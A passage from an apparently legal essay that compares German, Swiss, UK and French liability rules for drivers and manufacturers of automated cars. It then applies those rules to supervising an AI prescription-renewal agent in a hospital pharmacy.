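| Switzerland | Holding the wheel and constantly watching the car and the traffic | A request from the system, or obvious circumstances | Mainly the manufacturer, under general liability rules |
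| United Kingdom | Driving and monitoring | The end of a set period after a request to take over | The company that holds the authorisation, through regulatory penalties |
| France | Driving | Taking over, the end of a set period after a request, or disregarding the police or emergency vehicles | The manufacturer, under criminal law, if it was at fault |

Since 2017, section 1b of Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed drivers to turn away from the traffic while a highly or fully automated function drives, as long as they remain alert enough to take over without delay. Under section 1a, whoever activates the function still counts as the driver. According to a paper of the Bundestag, the German parliament, ordinary assistance systems do not meet the law's technical conditions, so looking away while using one can still be negligent. Riad and McGee were using such systems, so section 1b would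 not have helped them.

Until March 2025, Swiss law required drivers to keep hold of the wheel. Under the new ordinance, they may let go and need not watch the road constantly. They may do other things only within narrow limits, according to the transport ministry's explanatory notes, UVEK's *Verordnung über das automatisierte Fahren Erläuterungen* (2024). The Swiss roads office, ASTRA, tells the public that, in principle, drivers are not liable while the system has temporarily taken over the driving, and it expects manufacturers' liability to become more important. But a driver who breaches her remaining duties commits a traffic offence.

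The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does the most to protect the person in the driver's seat. This person, called the user-in-charge, has immunity from offences that arise from the way the car drives itself, but is still responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car issues a transition demand, a request to take over within a certain time, she becomes responsible for the driving again when that time runs out, even if she has not touched the wheel. The company behind the system can be fined or lose its authorisation, and it commits a crime if it withholds safety information from the authorities or gives them false safety information. In June 2025, the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

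French law, in force since September 2022, is the only one of the four that expressly makes the manufacturer criminally responsible for deaths and injuries while the system is driving. The prosecution must still prove fault, so a careful manufacturer is not guilty. French courts can also convict companies, which German courts cannot. After a fatal crash, French prosecutors therefore don't have to find the individual engineer who made the mistake, or charge the person in the driver's seat because she is the easiest to identify.

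### What a driver should have noticed

In Germany and Switzerland, a driver must take over, even if the system has not asked her to, if she recognises that the conditions for using it no longer exist or should have recognised this from obvious circumstances. The German provision refers to the conditions for the system's intended use, and the Swiss one to the conditions for using it safely and without obstructing traffic. The Swiss wording covers a malfunction more clearly, since a system can fail on the kind of road it was designed for.

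The rule is simple if the driver noticed the problem, but if she did not, the court has to decide whether she should have. The explanatory memorandum to the German bill mentions, as signs of a problem, other drivers honking at the car's bad driving and the car braking hard for no apparent reason.

Suppose the law allows a driver to read the news on her car's central screen while its motorway pilot drives at 120 km/h. She can notice heavy snow or honking from the next lane without watching the road. But if a van has broken down 300 metres ahead and the car is not slowing, she may miss a danger that anyone looking through the windscreen would see at once, even though the law allowed her to look away.

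The best reading is that a circumstance is obvious only if it would catch the attention of a driver who looks away no more than the law allows. On this reading, she would be responsible for ignoring the snow or the horns, but not for missing the van. If she did see the van, she would have to brake, because she would then know that the system was failing. A stricter reading would again require her to watch constantly, which would leave little of the right to look away.

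Some safety advocates come close to the stricter reading. The German road safety council (DVR) states in *Psychologische Anforderungen an die Nutzung automatisierter Fahrfunktionen* (2022) that automation does not release people from constant monitoring as long as they are legally the driver. Under section 1a they remain the driver, so this statement, taken literally, would make section 1b pointless. The council then explains that drivers must always be able to take over when asked, a much weaker demand that fits the law.

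France and the UK avoid most of this difficulty. French law requires the driver to act without a request from the system in two situations, when the police give an order or an emergency vehicle needs to pass. Under the UK Act, a car counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and lawfully with nobody monitoring it or the road. The Act therefore does not depend on the user to notice the van. The disadvantage is that a user who sees it and does nothing seems to keep her immunity.

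### A trap for drivers

Meyer and Zurkinden conclude that level 3 cars are largely a criminal liability trap in Switzerland. They discuss the draft of the ordinance, but the draft's rule on obvious circumstances is essentially the one now in force.

Critics mainly complain that drivers cannot tell what they may do while the car drives itself. According to the official report on the draft, texting was not yet possible with current technology. During the consultation, the canton of Basel-Landschaft objected that nobody could deduce this from the article, which seemed to require only that the driver remain ready to take over. It added that the traffic police could hardly enforce such a rule. A driver who reads a newspaper or answers an email will therefore not find out whether that was allowed unless something goes wrong.

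If the legislature does not specify which activities are permitted during automated driving, the courts set the limit of permitted risk case by case, after an accident has happened. Meyer and Zurkinden fear that hindsight will lead judges to treat a doubtful activity as forbidden, or to decide that the driver should have taken over sooner.

The UN regulation on motorway pilots adds to the problem by giving a driver ten seconds to respond. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car travels about 360 metres in that time. German law requires the driver to take over without delay, so a driver who needs eight seconds may be within the regulation's limit but still too slow under German law. When that law was still a draft, the German consumer federation (vzbv) complained in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017) that the bill defined neither a timely request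 to take over nor the system's intended use.

The criticism is convincing about the permitted activities. A government that approves a system on the basis of tests knows roughly how quickly people can return to driving from various activities, or can find out. It could publish a list that, for example, allows reading on the built-in screen and forbids sleeping or holding a laptop. The rule on obvious circumstances is easier to defend. If courts read it narrowly, it applies only to drivers who ignore something that would have startled a passenger. Without it, a driver who heard horns and felt the car swerve could keep reading until the system detected its own failure, which might never happen.

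### From the motorway to the pharmacy

The rules for driverless vehicles fit the chief pharmacist better than the rules for drivers do, because she decides how others will supervise the agent and does not sit beside it waiting to take over. In Switzerland, driverless vehicles may travel only on routes the authorities have approved, and the keeper, usually a company, must ensure that a remote operator supervises them. In unusual situations, the vehicle proposes a manoeuvre and the operator checks and confirms it. Germany has had similar rules since 2021, which also place most of the duties on the keeper.

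The pharmacy's checking plan already works much the same way, since a pharmacist decides on the renewals that the dose check stops. Several other requirements would also work without a special statute. The Swiss ordinance, the Schweizerischer Bundesrat's *Verordnung über das automatisierte Fahren* (2024), requires anyone who activates an automated system to have read the manual and be familiar with the system's functions and conditions of use. The car must record malfunctions and collisions together with the software version in use. It must also signal early enough that it needs human help, and reduce the danger by itself if nobody responds.

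The last of these needs some adaptation. A car can usually reduce the danger by stopping, and a prescribing agent can usually do so by withholding the medication. But a patient who runs out of insulin on a Saturday cannot wait until Monday for an answer. For such drugs, the agent should send an unanswered request to a second pharmacist after an hour or two instead of leaving the prescription on hold.

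The rule on obvious circumstances transfers well if courts read it narrowly. Suppose the hospital tells the pharmacist on duty that he need not read ordinary renewals and may serve patients at the counter. A court should then ask what he would have noticed there. If a woman asks him why she now has to take her methotrexate every day, he must stop the agent's methotrexate renewals and find out what happened. He is not to blame for missing the same error in a file he had no reason to open.

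The right to look away does not transfer as easily, because it depends on someone having examined the system beforehand. Swiss law requires type approval, an official finding that a type of vehicle or system meets the technical requirements. The manufacturer must declare the operating domain, and the system must detect when it is reaching the limits of that domain. Outside it, the automation is unavailable and the driver has only ordinary assistance systems, according to BFU (2025), the Swiss accident prevention body. The UN regulation originally covered only roads with separate carriageways, no pedestrians or cyclists, and speeds of up to 60 km/h, but was later extended to 130 km/h.

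A general-purpose agent often has no clear operating domain, so it cannot warn the pharmacist when it leaves one. For the same reason, the pharmacist cannot be expected to notice when the conditions for using the agent no longer hold unless the hospital has told him what they are.

Approval also depends on having rules to test against. An automated car must obey the traffic rules, keep a suitable distance and adapt to road conditions, and an examiner can design tests for each. Prescribing can be tested similarly, against maximum doses, required blood tests and known drug interactions, but there are few such rules for answering the hospital's mail. An authority could therefore approve an agent for renewing blood pressure tablets long before it could approve one for general office work.

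Updates would need control as well. The Swiss ordinance requires manufacturers to hold a valid certificate for how they manage software updates, and nobody may use the automated system if the certificate lapses. A developer that replaces its model every two weeks could probably meet such a requirement only by testing each version on the approved task.

A legislature could regulate a narrow prescribing agent in the same way as an automated motorway driving system. It might allow the agent to renew prescriptions for adults on stable doses of listed drugs, require it to reject all other requests, and free the pharmacist on duty from reading the renewals. The French rule on manufacturers would be a good model for the developer's criminal liability, since freeing the pharmacist is easier to justify to an injured patient if a careless developer can be convicted.

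Without such a law, the chief pharmacist can adopt the safeguards but cannot grant anyone immunity. She can tell the pharmacist on duty in writing that he need not check ordinary renewals. If one of these renewals poisons a patient, the instruction will help him because it shows what his job was. It will not protect her, because the court will ask what evidence she had for the instruction when she wrote it.
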